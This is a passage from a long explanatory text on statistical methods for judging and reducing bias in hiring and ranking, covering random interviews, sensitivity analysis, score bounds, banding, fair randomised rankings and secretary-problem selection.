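The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The employer therefore needs 864 random interviews. Since these are 5% of its slots, it must hold 17,280 interviews in total. If it interviews one applicant in 20, as the firm Li and colleagues studied did, it needs 345,600 applicants, which that firm would have taken 13 years to receive.

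| Success rates, A and B | Random interviews per group | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 2% | 135 | 108,000 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 345,600 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,207 | 2.6 million |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 308,000 |

With its 88,666 applications, the firm would have had about 222 random interviews and roughly a 30% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 10% and 5%. If it had drawn applicants without regard to group, and group B made up 13% of the pool, it would have needed about 588,000 applicants instead of 345,600.

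The firm would lose few hires by comparison. If ordinary interviews led to a hire 20% of the time and random ones 7.5% of the time, it would make about 194 hires per 1,000 interviews instead of 200. A larger share of random slots would give an answer sooner. If 20% of slots were random, the firm would need 86,400 applicants but would make only 175 hires per 1,000 interviews.

An employer can also learn faster by measuring something finer than success or failure. The earlier comparison of employees' output needed only about 63 hires from each group, because output was a continuous measure and the gap was half a standard deviation. The employer could also put the random slots just below the cut-off, where applicants are more likely to succeed and its decisions are most likely to change, but it would then learn nothing about people far below the cut-off.

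### Objections and replies

Exploration supplies missing outcomes, but those outcomes are still proxies. Li and colleagues count an applicant as good if the firm hires them, so a prejudiced interview panel would make group B look weak no matter how many of its members were interviewed. In Cowgill's example, if interviewers recorded only 30% of X's successes, X would appear to pass 18% of the time against 20% for Y, and the software would learn to prefer Y even if candidates were selected at random. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their results as showing whether a firm can do better by its own standards. An employer can go further by hiding the selection method from interviewers and comparing several measures of performance.

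Managers later in the process can also undo exploration. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) used nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. The shortlists did little for the diversity of hires when the screening software and the managers valued the same things, because the managers would also rank the added women low. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting people whom managers would probably overlook but would still find competitive. This increased diversity in their simulations with little loss of quality, but the study did not test it in live hiring.

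Applicant pools change, so an answer that took 13 years to collect might describe people who no longer apply. The screening method can also change the pool. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 85% of applicants continued when they only had to confirm their interest, compared with 40% when they had to record an interview, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Small, continuous exploration suits a changing pool better than a single large trial, but its results will always be somewhat out of date.

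A firm that hires a few people a year can't detect any plausible difference on its own. Employers using the same screening software could pool their results if the jobs and the measures of success were similar enough. But Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varies widely between firms, so a pooled average might not describe any of them.

The ethical objection is that filling a slot at random takes an opportunity from someone with a higher score in order to produce data. Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomisation as taboo or unethical. One reply is that chance already decides many cases, such as when it determines which screener an applicant gets or the order in which software reads the résumés, and nobody learns from it. This reply is strongest when applicants have nearly equal scores, where some people favour lotteries for fairness alone. It is weaker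 when the employer has good reason to think one applicant is much better.

Employers can reduce the harm to applicants by adding interviews instead of taking them from other applicants. Cowgill's experiment guaranteed interviews to some applicants and made nobody less likely to get one, though it took more staff time. Random hiring is harder to defend than random interviewing, because a person who leaves another job and then fails in the new one bears much of the harm. But from interviews alone, an employer learns only what interviewers think of applicants, which is weaker evidence of who can do the job.

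## How can a technique be judged under several assumptions at once?

Random interviews can take years to give an answer, and most employers will never run them. In the meantime, employers still have to choose a selection rule without knowing whether their scores are biased. They can, however, calculate how each rule would perform under every assumption they take seriously, and how much bias it would take to change their choice. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It has four steps:

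1. List the plausible bias assumptions.
2. Calculate what each technique gains or loses under each assumption.
3. Find the break-even point, the amount of bias at which one technique overtakes another.
4. Look for outside evidence that the true amount of bias is above or below that point.

For simple selection rules, step 2 takes only arithmetic. For techniques that retrain a model, an employer can simulate each assumption, as Akpinar and colleagues did when they injected known biases into synthetic data.

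### Working through the two worlds

In both worlds of the earlier example, group B's scores average 0.5 below group A's. The gap comes from a markdown in World 1 and from lower ability in World 2. The employer selects 10% of all applicants. The half adjustment in the table adds 0.25, half the gap, to every B score.

| Rule | Share selected, A and B | Average true ability of those selected, World 1 | Average true ability of those selected, World 2 |
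|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 14.2% and 5.8% | 1.704 | 1.559 |
| Half adjustment | 12.2% and 7.8% | 1.741 | 1.546 |
| Four-fifths rule | 11.1% and 8.9% | 1.751 | 1.529 |
| Demographic parity | 10% and 10% | 1.755 | 1.505 |

Compared with taking the highest scores, demographic parity raises the average ability of hires by 0.051 in World 1 and lowers it by 0.054 in World 2. Choosing the wrong method in either world lowers that average by about 3%. The choice matters much more to group B than to the employer, because parity raises the group's selection rate by almost three quarters.

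The gap may also be due partly to bias and partly to ability. Switching from highest scores to parity removes 4.2 of every 100 A applicants, whose scores average 1.17, and brings in 4.2 of every 100 B applicants, whose scores average 0.92. The added applicants are better on average only if evaluators marked them down by more than the difference between those averages, which is 0.26 before rounding. So parity selects better people on average if bias accounts for more than about half of the 0.5 gap.

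An employer can do this calculation with its own scores by comparing the average score of the people a rule would remove with that of the people it would bring in. In the opening example, with eight applicants and four interviews, the best of the first four rules in that table changes three times as the bias factor β rises.

| If β is | The best rule is | Scores of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|
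| Below 1.03 | Highest scores | 88, 81, 79, 74 |
| 1.03 to 1.13 | Rooney rule | 88, 81, 79, 72 |
| 1.13 to 1.21 | Demographic parity | 88, 81, 72, 70 |
| Above 1.21 | Score adjustment by 1.25 | 88, 72, 70, 67 |

The Rooney rule breaks even at β = 74/72, or about 1.03, far below the average threshold of 1.85 in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*.

A break-even point also depends on assumptions. In the two worlds, it changes little with how selective the employer is, from 0.25 if the employer takes the top 30% of applicants to 0.27 if it takes the top 1%. Noise in the scores matters more. If half of the variation in each group's scores is noise, the break-even point rises to 0.38, because a high score is more often luck in a group whose true average is lower.

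### Evidence about which side the truth is on

The employer only needs to know whether the bias exceeds the break-even point of 0.26 standard deviations. The two large American correspondence studies described earlier imply markdowns of about 0.22 and 0.07, which would both favour leaving the scores alone. But firms vary widely, and those studies don't measure any bias in the qualifications themselves.

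An unbiased count of each employee's output would be better evidence. The earlier comparison of A and B hires with equal, noise-free scores needed about 63 hires from each group to tell a markdown of 0.5 from zero. To tell it from the break-even point of 0.26, the firm needs about 265 from each group, because the difference is about half as large. With that many hires, the margin of error is about 0.17. If B hires did better by 0.45, the plausible range would run from 0.28 to 0.62, and parity would be the better rule. If they did better by 0.35, the range would include the break-even point, and the firm still couldn't tell which rule was better.

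### Choosing when the evidence doesn't settle it

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how to make a decision without first declaring one of several theories true. An employer can start by discarding any rule that another rule equals or beats under every assumption. For example, in both worlds, adding 0.75 to group B's scores gives worse results than parity. None of the four rules in the first table is worse than another in both worlds, so the employer needs another criterion to choose among them.

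Manski discusses three ways to do this. One uses regret, the economists' term for how far a rule falls short of the best rule available in the same world.

| Rule | Lowest average ability in either world | Regret in World 1 | Regret in World 2 | Average if the worlds are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1.559 | 0.051 | 0 | 1.631 |
| Half adjustment | 1.546 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 1.644 |
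| Four-fifths rule | 1.529 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 1.640 |
| Demographic parity | 1.505 | 0 | 0.054 | 1.630 |

(The regrets come from unrounded figures.)

The worst-case criterion picks the rule whose worst result is best, which here means selecting the candidates with the highest scores. Every rule does worst in World 2, because group B really is less able there, so World 1 has no effect on the choice.

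The smallest-regret criterion picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the half adjustment. Its largest regret is about a quarter of that for highest scores or parity. Its adjustment of 0.25 is halfway between no markdown and a markdown of 0.5. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) derives a similar result for a more general problem, in which the smallest-regret rule sets its threshold at the midpoint of the bounds.

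Manski shows that splitting a choice can also reduce regret. If an employer filled 49% of its vacancies by parity and the rest by highest scores, its largest regret would be 0.026. The half adjustment does even better because it swaps only the applicants with the closest scores.

Under choice by weighted probability, the employer assigns each world a probability and picks the rule with the best average result, weighted by those probabilities. Parity beats picking the highest scores if World 1 has more than a 51% chance. If the employer can adjust scores by any amount, the best adjustment is the average markdown it expects. An employer that gives World 1 a 30% chance should therefore add 0.15 to group B's scores, though the 30% is hard to justify.

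Some versions of worst-case choice compare rules by their gain over current practice. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* proves that this criterion can keep the current rule whenever its threshold lies within the range of uncertainty. In the two worlds, an employer would keep whichever rule it already used, whether highest scores or parity.

### Bounds on missing outcomes

The same approach works for unrecorded outcomes. Suppose a firm hires 20 of 100 applicants from a group and 15 of those hired succeed. The success rate for the whole group would be 15% if all 80 rejected applicants would have failed, and 95% if all 80 would have succeeded. Without further assumptions, it could be anything in between. Manski shows that the width of such a range always equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 80%, so adding applicants does not narrow the range if that share stays the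 same.

Assumptions about the rejected applicants narrow the range.

| Assumption about the 80 rejected applicants | Success rate for all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 15% to 95% |
| No more likely to succeed than those hired | 15% to 75% |
| Also at least one third as likely | 35% to 75% |
| Also at least half as likely | 45% to 75% |
| Exactly as likely | 75% |

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable. Statisticians often adopt the assumption in the last row, but in hiring it implies that the firm's screening was worthless. The assumption in the second row is plausible if the screeners have any skill, though strong prejudice could make it false for one group.

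Suppose the firm also hired 10 of 100 applicants from another group, and 8 succeeded. If the rejected applicants are between half as likely and equally likely to succeed as those hired, the group's success rate is between 44% and 80%. That range contains the first group's 45% to 75%, so the firm can't tell which group is more able.

Random assignment to recruiters can narrow the range of possible success rates without any assumption about rejected applicants. In the earlier example of three recruiters, the strict one hired 40% of group A, and 75% of those hired succeeded, so the group's success rate is between 30% and 90%. The middle recruiter's results give a range of 42% to 82%, and the lenient one's give 52% to 72%. Since all three saw equivalent applicants, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 52% and 72%. For group B the range is 42% to 82%. The earlier estimate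 of 60% for both groups depended on fitting a straight line through the three recruiters' results. Without that line, the data do not show that the groups are equally able.

This is of little help to a firm that interviews one applicant in twenty. If its most lenient recruiter interviews 6% of applicants and 11% of those get the job, the share of the whole pool that would get the job if interviewed could be anything from 0.7% to 94.7%.

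### How much bias it takes to overturn a finding

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how many wrong records would reverse a conclusion about fairness. They studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The records count arrests, so they miss people who reoffend without being caught. To simplify the analysis, the researchers assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed some white reoffenders.

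According to the records, COMPAS is calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at about the same rate. If 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being recorded, COMPAS could fail the test for calibration. At 7%, it might fail whatever scores these hidden reoffenders had. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough for it to fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10.

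Accounting for hidden cases can also remove an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues used sentencing data from Pennsylvania to build a tool that seemed to overestimate how likely white offenders were to reoffend. The tool could be calibrated if about 3% of the white offenders had reoffended without being recorded. That would be 1,001 hidden cases, or 6.9% of all the white offenders who truly reoffended.

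These are extreme cases, in which the errors fall where they change the result most. They show that a small bias could overturn a finding, not that it probably would. An employer can do a similar calculation with supervisors' ratings. Suppose that among hires with the same test score, supervisors rate 70 of 100 from group A as good and 60 of 100 from group B. The test seems to overrate group B, but the gap disappears if supervisors wrongly rated one in seven good B workers (10 of 70) as poor.

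Some findings hold up better under different assumptions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had repayment records for only about a third, because the rest never became loans. Applicants with and without loans may also have differed in ways the data did not record. Rambachan and colleagues therefore assumed that applicants without loans were at most a certain number of times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans, and varied that number.

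Among funded loans, a credit score's error was 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those above the median. That gap could disappear only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans. The bank's staff can debate whether 1.69 is realistic more easily than whether the data are biased. Among funded loans, there was almost no gap in another measure of accuracy, how well the score ranked risky applicants above safe ones.

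Uncertainty about unrecorded differences also matters for individual applicants. Rambachan and colleagues built a more cautious score that allowed for applicants without loans being twice as likely to default. If the bank had funded only the safest third of applications, switching to that score would have changed its decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Allowing for several biases at once can leave the value of a fairness measure almost entirely uncertain. *The Fragility of Fairness* provides software that computes the best and worst values a measure could take under a chosen amount of bias, using only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. On a dataset about adults' incomes, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds could have been as unfair as the measure allows, even if at most 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing. Across 14 datasets, demographic parity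 was the measure least affected by bias, since it does not use outcomes. The paper recommends starting with very few assumptions and adding others one at a time, so that analysts can see which ones most affect the result.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends these methods, again using COMPAS. It puts bounds on measures of whether a decision would have changed if the person's race, age or sex had been different.

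Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. When the data show that the current algorithm does not offer the best available trade-off between the two, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An employer could adopt such an alternative without settling the argument about bias. The October 2026 draft contains the theory, and the researchers are still working on applications to real data.

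### Applications to hiring and ranking

Most of these studies concern loans or criminal justice. In hiring, Li and colleagues estimated missing interview results from similar applicants instead of computing bounds. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) uses correspondence studies to compute bounds on how many individual jobs involve discrimination.

Suppose a job receives two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and the employer calls back only the two white applicants. An employer who ignored race and called back two of the four would choose that pair one time in six. Among jobs with two callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, at most 56% of employers did not discriminate, and 34% called back only the white applicants. So at most 27% (1/6 × 0.56 ÷ 0.34) of the employers who called back only the white applicants did not discriminate. In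 a later study of recent graduates, the upper limit was 15%.

Kline and Walters then considered a regulator deciding which employers to investigate, who considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed case. If the regulator trusts their statistical model, it should investigate when the probability of discrimination exceeds 80%. But other patterns of discrimination also fit the data. A regulator guarding against the worst of them should investigate whenever the model's probability exceeds 18%, because it might otherwise overlook a very large number of employers that each discriminate a little. In the two-world example, guarding against the worst case favoured leaving the scores alone, but here it favours more investigation.

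In ranking, the uncertainty may be about who belongs to which group. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, consider systems that guess applicants' gender or race. In one example, a tool ranks Bob, Charles, Alicia and Clair in that order but mislabels Charles as female and Clair as male, so the ranking looks balanced even though both women are at the bottom. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the labelling errors, the same data can come from a perfectly fair ranking process or from one that is as unfair as possible.

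An auditor can still measure the fairness of a ranking when some group labels are wrong, given an assumption about the errors. Suppose that errors in the labels are unrelated to scores within each true group, and that 90% of the people labelled as men and 90% of those labelled as women are labelled correctly. The measured gap in how often members of one group rank above members of the other is then 80% of the true gap, so the auditor can multiply it by 1.25 to get the true gap.

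### The list of assumptions is also a choice

An employer who wants to keep its current rule could list only mild biases. For the same scores, the smallest-regret rule adds about 0.1 to group B's scores if the list stops at a markdown of 0.2, and about 0.4 if the list runs to 0.8. A markdown of 0.8 would mean that group B is really the more able group.

The break-even point is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on the list of assumptions. Someone who thinks the markdown is 0.1 and someone who thinks it is 0.4 can agree that parity helps when the markdown is above 0.26, and then argue about the evidence for each figure. They must still agree on how noisy the scores are and that evaluators mark everyone in group B down by the same amount.

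An employer that lists every assumption consistent with its data may get a range as wide as 15% to 95%, and few rules will be better under all of those assumptions. The employer can shorten the list by dropping assumptions that conflict with evidence. For example, equal spreads in the two groups' scores count against a constant bias factor. The employer should record its reason for dropping each assumption.

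Manski acknowledges that this kind of analysis covers only "known unknowns", the possibilities somebody thought to list. An employer comparing World 1 with World 2 might never consider that group B's scores are lower because its members expect less from the job and so prepare less. The scores would then be accurate, as in World 2, but the best remedy might be to make the job more attractive, and the employer would not discover that by comparing selection rules.

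## How can candidates be ranked when their scores cannot be fully trusted?

A break-even point helps an employer choose one rule for a whole pool of candidates. An employer can also account for its uncertainty about each score when ranking candidates, so that a one-point lead doesn't decide who gets an interview.

Salem and colleagues give an example in which an employer can interview two of three candidates, who score 82, 68 and 67. Each score is accurate to within 3 points. The candidate on 82 has a true ability of at least 79, which neither of the others can reach. The true ability of the candidate on 68 could be anywhere from 65 to 71, and that of the candidate on 67 from 64 to 70. If every error of up to 3 points is equally likely, there is about a 35% chance that the candidate on 67 is better than the one on 68.

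### Comparing only the candidates whom the scores can separate

The score ranges produce a partial order here. The candidate who scored 82 ranks above the other two, but their ranges overlap, so neither of them ranks above the other.

Two candidates' score ranges can both overlap a third's without overlapping each other. With ranges of ±3, a score of 80 overlaps with 75, and 75 overlaps with 70, but 80 still ranks above 70. Unlike an ordinary ranking with ties, a partial order can record all three facts.

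Partial orders can also come from qualifications instead of scores. Someone with both industry experience and an MBA ranks above someone with only one of these, but a candidate with only the experience and a candidate with only the MBA are not ranked against each other. When an employer uses two measures, such as work experience and college grades, one candidate ranks above another only if their range is higher on both.

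Salem and colleagues describe the process in five steps:

1. Collect and clean data from past hiring, such as test scores, work experience and the job performance of those hired.
2. Estimate how uncertain and how biased the scores are, using that data and social science research.
3. Turn the estimates into a range for each candidate, and the ranges into a partial order.
4. Adapt the selection method to favour candidates whom nobody outranks, and draw lots where the order does not separate people.
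5. Audit the process, with a documented reason for each decision.

#### Building the ranges

Setting the score ranges takes most of the judgement. If software learned to score people from past applicants, the employer can base the width of each range on the amount of training data for that candidate's group. In a simple statistical model, errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If the software learned from 2,500 men and 100 women, the ranges for women would therefore be five times as wide as those for men.

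An employer that knows whether scores tend to be too high or too low can also shift the range. If scores in one group are typically 2 points too low, with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 83 becomes a range of 84 to 86, one standard deviation either side of 85. When interviewers do the scoring, several can rate each candidate independently, and the range can run from the lowest rating to the highest.

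Salem and Gupta (2024) tested the methods in *Secretary Problems with Biased Evaluations Using Partial Ordinal Information* on records of job seekers in computing. According to Salem and colleagues, the case study used a computer science test as the measure of ability. A statistical model scored women 16.95 points lower than men whose other attributes were the same. The researchers regarded this as bias because men and women had similar test scores. A fixed deduction is a larger share of a low score than of a high one, so they calculated the correction factor at two scores, half a standard deviation below the average and half above it. The two factors set the ends of each woman's range of corrected scores. If they were calculated at 400 and 500, a woman scoring 450 would get a range of about 465 to 469.

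In *Bridging Algorithms, Law and Practice*, Gupta (2023) ran an experiment selecting 25 people from a pool of 612 and concluded that both quotas and treating men and women as impossible to compare overcorrected. That conclusion depends on how much of the gap between men's and women's scores was bias. Women averaged 455 on the test in the training data and men 478, so someone who assumed the scores were accurate would see less to correct.

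#### From a partial order to a shortlist

The same score ranges can lead to different shortlists. In the pool of eight, ranges of ±3 left the candidates scoring 74, 72 and 70 competing for the fourth place. This happens when an employer picks every candidate whom nobody outranks, sets them aside, and repeats with the rest until the places run out. If the employer then draws lots, each of the three has a 33% chance of getting the place.

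Alternatively, the employer could fill one place at a time, choosing at random from the remaining candidates whom nobody outranks. Once the candidate who scored 81 has a place, the 74 competes with the 79, because their ranges overlap. Overall, the 74 has a 50% chance of a place, and the 72 and the 70 have 25% each. Group B, whose best scores are 72 and 70, can expect 0.5 places under this procedure and 0.67 under the previous one, compared with none if the employer sorts by score.

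Gupta suggests a minimum standard for such procedures, called ranked demographic parity. A candidate who ranks above another must have at least as good a chance of selection, and candidates in equivalent positions in the order must have equal chances. Both procedures meet this standard here, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Score banding

Personnel psychologists have long used a simpler method called score banding. The employer treats everyone within a certain distance of the top score as tied, then chooses among them by other means, such as interviews, experience or lots. A common formula for the distance is

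band width = 1.96 × s × √(2 × (1 − r))

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the test's reliability, the correlation between two sittings of it. If s is 10 and r is 0.85, the band is 10.7 points wide. With a top score of 95, everyone who scored 85 or more is tied.

Fixed bands can separate candidates with nearly equal scores because of where the top score happens to fall. Suppose three candidates score 82, 68 and 67, and bands 6 points wide are counted down from the top score. The candidates on 68 and 67 share a band, 62 to 68. If the top score were 81 instead, the bands would be 75 to 81, 68 to 74 and 61 to 67, and the candidate on 68 would rank above the one on 67. A sliding band avoids this because it starts again from the highest remaining score after each selection. Once the top candidate is selected, the band runs from 62 to 68, and a lottery gives each of the other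 two a 50% chance of the next place.

Salem and colleagues cite court decisions that accepted banding, and present score ranges as an extension of it. The ranges in those cases all had the same width and were centred on the score, whereas their method lets width and position vary from person to person.

#### The dispute over banding

Critics object that banding, which treats scores within a set range as tied, is inconsistent. An employer might tie 95 with 85 because the difference could be due to chance, yet rank 85 above 84, which ignores a ten-point gap while acting on a one-point gap. Applied consistently, the reasoning would tie all candidates. A partial order avoids this objection because it can leave 84 and 85 unranked against each other and still rank 84 below 95.

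Another objection, which also applies to partial orders, is that failing to prove two people differ doesn't make them equal. The higher scorer is still more likely to have the higher true score. On the test just described, if true scores follow a normal distribution, someone who scores 85 has only about a 5% chance of a higher true score than someone who scores 95, so an employer that draws lots between them is ignoring good evidence.

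Defenders of banding reply that employers want good workers, not good test-takers. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31, which means the person who scored 85 has about a 41% chance of doing the job better than the person who scored 95. This percentage reflects everything that affects performance, while the earlier one reflects only the noise in the test score. Both are correct, and the dispute is partly about which kind of uncertainty the band should reflect. A band 10.7 points wide accounts only for the noise in the test.

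An employer can break ties within a band by lottery, which gives everyone in it an equal chance. Preferring members of an underrepresented group will raise that group's share more than a lottery would, but the employer will face harder legal questions.

### Giving people the chance they deserve

Overlap is a yes-or-no test, so two ranges that barely touch count the same as two that nearly coincide. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, use the amount of overlap instead. They start from the principle that if one person is at least as good as another with a certain probability, a fair policy should treat that person at least as well with at least that probability. For whole rankings, they call a method φ-fair if, for every person and every k,

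chance that the method puts the person in the top k ≥ φ × chance that the person truly belongs in the top k

where φ is a number from 0 to 1. At φ = 0 the employer can rank however it likes. At φ = 1 everyone's chance of a place matches their chance of deserving it. The candidate on 67 belongs in the top two with a probability of 35%, so at φ = 1 the employer must give that candidate an interview 35% of the time.

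To apply the rule, the employer needs a probability for each possible value of a candidate's ability, not just a range. A fully fair ranking is then easy to compute. A computer randomly draws an ability for each candidate according to these probabilities and sorts the candidates by their draws. Each candidate's chance of landing in the top k exactly equals the probability that they belong there.

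For values of φ between 0 and 1, the employer could use this random ranking with probability φ and sort by expected ability the rest of the time. Singh and colleagues show that a linear program, a standard optimisation method, can do better. It works in two stages:

1. It finds the chance that each candidate should have of each position, so that expected ability near the top is as high as possible while every candidate still gets the required share.
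2. It converts that table of chances into a weighted list of ordinary rankings, and the employer draws one of them.

Singh and colleagues report that this is feasible for several hundred candidates.

In the example with three candidates, the rules compare as follows, again assuming that all errors within 3 points are equally likely.

| Rule | Chance for the 82 | Chance for the 68 | Chance for the 67 | Average total ability of the two chosen | Chance that they are the best two |
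|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100% | 100% | 0% | 150 | 65% |
| Lots between overlapping ranges, or in a sliding band | 100% | 50% | 50% | 149.5 | 50% |
| φ = 0.5 | 100% | 83% | 17% | 149.8 | 60% |
| φ = 1 | 100% | 65% | 35% | 149.7 | 55% |

Every form of randomising involves some loss for the employer, though here it is at most half a point out of 150. The 50:50 lottery is also unfair by Singh and colleagues' standard. The candidate on 68 has a 65% chance of belonging in the top two but only a 50% chance of being selected, so the lottery is 0.77-fair.

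The difference between the methods grows as the ranges widen. If scores are accurate only to within 8 points, the range for the candidate who scored 82 starts at 74, while the ranges for those who scored 68 and 67 end at 76 and 75, so all three overlap. A lottery among candidates with overlapping ranges gives each a 67% chance of a place, so the top scorer misses out a third of the time despite having a more than 99.9% chance of belonging in the top two. At φ = 1, the top scorer almost always gets a place, and the candidates who scored 68 and 67 have chances of 56% and 44%.

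#### When equal chances make sense

Equal lotteries are easier to defend when an employer trusts the ends of the score ranges but not the probabilities inside them. Suppose it knows only that either the candidate who scored 68 or the one who scored 67 could be better. If it gives the lower scorer a 35% chance and that candidate is better, it will choose the right person only 35% of the time. With equal chances, it will choose the right person half the time, whichever candidate is better. The employer in the two worlds favoured the half adjustment for the same reason, to limit its largest regret. Some research funders also draw lots among grant applications that reviewers cannot rank against each other.

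The 35% depends on the shape of the errors. If errors follow a normal distribution and 95% of them fall within 3 points, the chance is 32%. If 3 points is instead the standard deviation, the chance is 41%. An employer that cannot choose between these figures may prefer an equal lottery between the two candidates. This reasoning is much weaker for the candidate on 82 with ranges of ±8, because almost any plausible error pattern would leave that candidate on top.

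#### Tests on films and conference papers

Singh and colleagues used 100,000 film ratings to test how much randomising worsens rankings. They hid 90% of the ratings, estimated each film's average from the rest, and compared fully fair rankings with rankings sorted by estimate. The fair rankings lost less than one percentage point on a standard measure of ranking quality, and at most 2% under the most extreme settings tested. The researchers note that the industry would consider a 2% loss substantial.

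They also ran a live trial at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. Their system recommended papers to attendees and randomly assigned each user to rankings sorted by estimated relevance or to rankings that used a random draw around each estimate. Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system.

| Average per user | Sorted by estimate (213 users) | Random draws (248 users) |
|---|---|---|
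| Pages of recommendations viewed | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Abstracts read | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| PDFs read | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bookmarks added | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The random draws roughly halved the number of papers that hardly anyone saw. None of the differences in the table were statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much. But the trial was too small to rule out real harm, and users with the random draws read 28% fewer abstracts. Browsing papers also differs from hiring. Every paper had already passed peer review, a poor recommendation wastes only a few seconds, and the researchers chose the width of the uncertainty themselves.

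### When candidates arrive one at a time

Recruiters often can't wait to see everyone before making a decision. Mathematicians study this as the secretary problem, in which applicants arrive in random order and the employer must accept or reject each one immediately. With a single reliable ranking, the best strategy is to reject the first 37% (1/e) of applicants and then accept the first one who beats everybody so far. In a large pool, this strategy finds the best applicant about 37% of the time.

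When only some pairs of applicants can be compared, the employer can aim for someone whom nobody outranks. Freij and Wästlund (2018), in *Partially ordered secretaries*, prove that a 37% chance of success is still possible for any partial order. Their strategy gives each arriving applicant a random number. At any moment, the employer can trace a chain among those seen so far, starting with the lowest-numbered applicant and moving each time to the lowest-numbered person who outranks the current one, until nobody ranks higher. After the first 37% of the time, the employer accepts the first new arrival who ends the chain. *The secretary problem on an unknown poset* (2011) reaches the same bound with a different method (a poset is a partially ordered set). It notes that a complete ranking is, in this sense, the hardest case.

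A recent result describes how much easier the task becomes when more people are acceptable. Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, consider employers who judge people on several criteria, such as education and experience, without combining them into one score. Success means accepting someone whom nobody else matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. If the criteria are independent and M is the expected number of such people, the best strategy's chance of failure approaches

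2 ÷ (M × ln M)

as the pool grows. Among 1,000 applicants judged on two independent criteria, M is about 7.5, which gives a failure rate of roughly 13%, compared with 63% for an employer looking for the single best person in one ranking. The formula is exact only in the limit, so the 13% is a rough guide.

The gain depends on how the criteria are related. The formula also holds for criteria that follow a joint normal distribution, provided none of them is fully determined by the others. However, Cristi and colleagues construct another pattern of dependence in which even an employer who knows the distribution can't succeed more than about 58% of the time in the limit, the same as with one criterion. The standard for success is also low. An applicant with the most education and almost no experience counts as acceptable, even if no recruiter would choose that person.

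#### Guarantees about total ability

Salem and Gupta set a more demanding goal of hiring up to k people with the highest total ability while seeing only a partial order of the candidates. They measure a strategy by its worst case, the largest possible ratio of the best team's total ability to the average total ability of the team the strategy picks.

This ratio has to grow with the width of the partial order, which is the largest number of people who are all unranked against one another. Suppose an employer has one place and four candidates who are unranked against one another. One of them may be worth far more than the other three combined, but the employer cannot tell which. Any strategy gives at least one of them a chance of 25% or less, so in the worst case it achieves at most about a quarter of the best possible result on average. If a strategy never selects someone whom nobody outranks,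 the ratio has no upper limit.

Gupta outlines a strategy that comes within a constant factor of this lower bound. The employer randomly assigns each applicant to one of k streams, which act like independent selection committees. It observes an initial sample without hiring anyone, uses it to estimate the width, and takes a larger sample if the width is too great. Each stream then accepts the first applicant whom nobody in the sample outranks, and closes.

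The guarantee describes how losses can grow with the width w, not the losses employers should expect. Gupta gives an upper bound of order 2e³ × (2w + 1). For a width of 4 that is about 360, so the proof alone would allow the best team to be hundreds of times better than the one chosen. Because the bound grows with w, Gupta points out that anything that makes more candidates comparable, such as a better test, improves the worst case.

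If candidates can be compared only within their own group, the width is the number of groups. An employer with four groups and five places could run a separate search in each group and hire an average of 1.25 people from each. *Fairness and Bias in Online Selection* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2025) studies similar problems, where comparisons are meaningful only within a group, for example because the groups come from different schools.

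#### Biased predictions before the interview

Software may also predict each applicant's value before they arrive. *Fair Secretaries with Unfair Predictions* (Balkanski, Ma and Maggiori, 2024) shows that a leading algorithm that uses such predictions can have no chance of accepting the best applicant when the predictions undervalue that applicant, even though it guarantees a good result on average.

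One selection method keeps the best applicant's chance of being hired above a fixed minimum, however biased the predictions are. It also ensures that the person hired falls short of the best applicant by at most four times the largest prediction error. If no prediction is off by more than 5 points, for instance, the person hired will be at most 20 points below the best applicant. The method assumes that the employer learns an applicant's true value on meeting them, but interviews don't reveal it. If interviewers share the software's bias, the guarantees no longer apply.

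### Where the methods can go wrong

#### A bias nobody noticed

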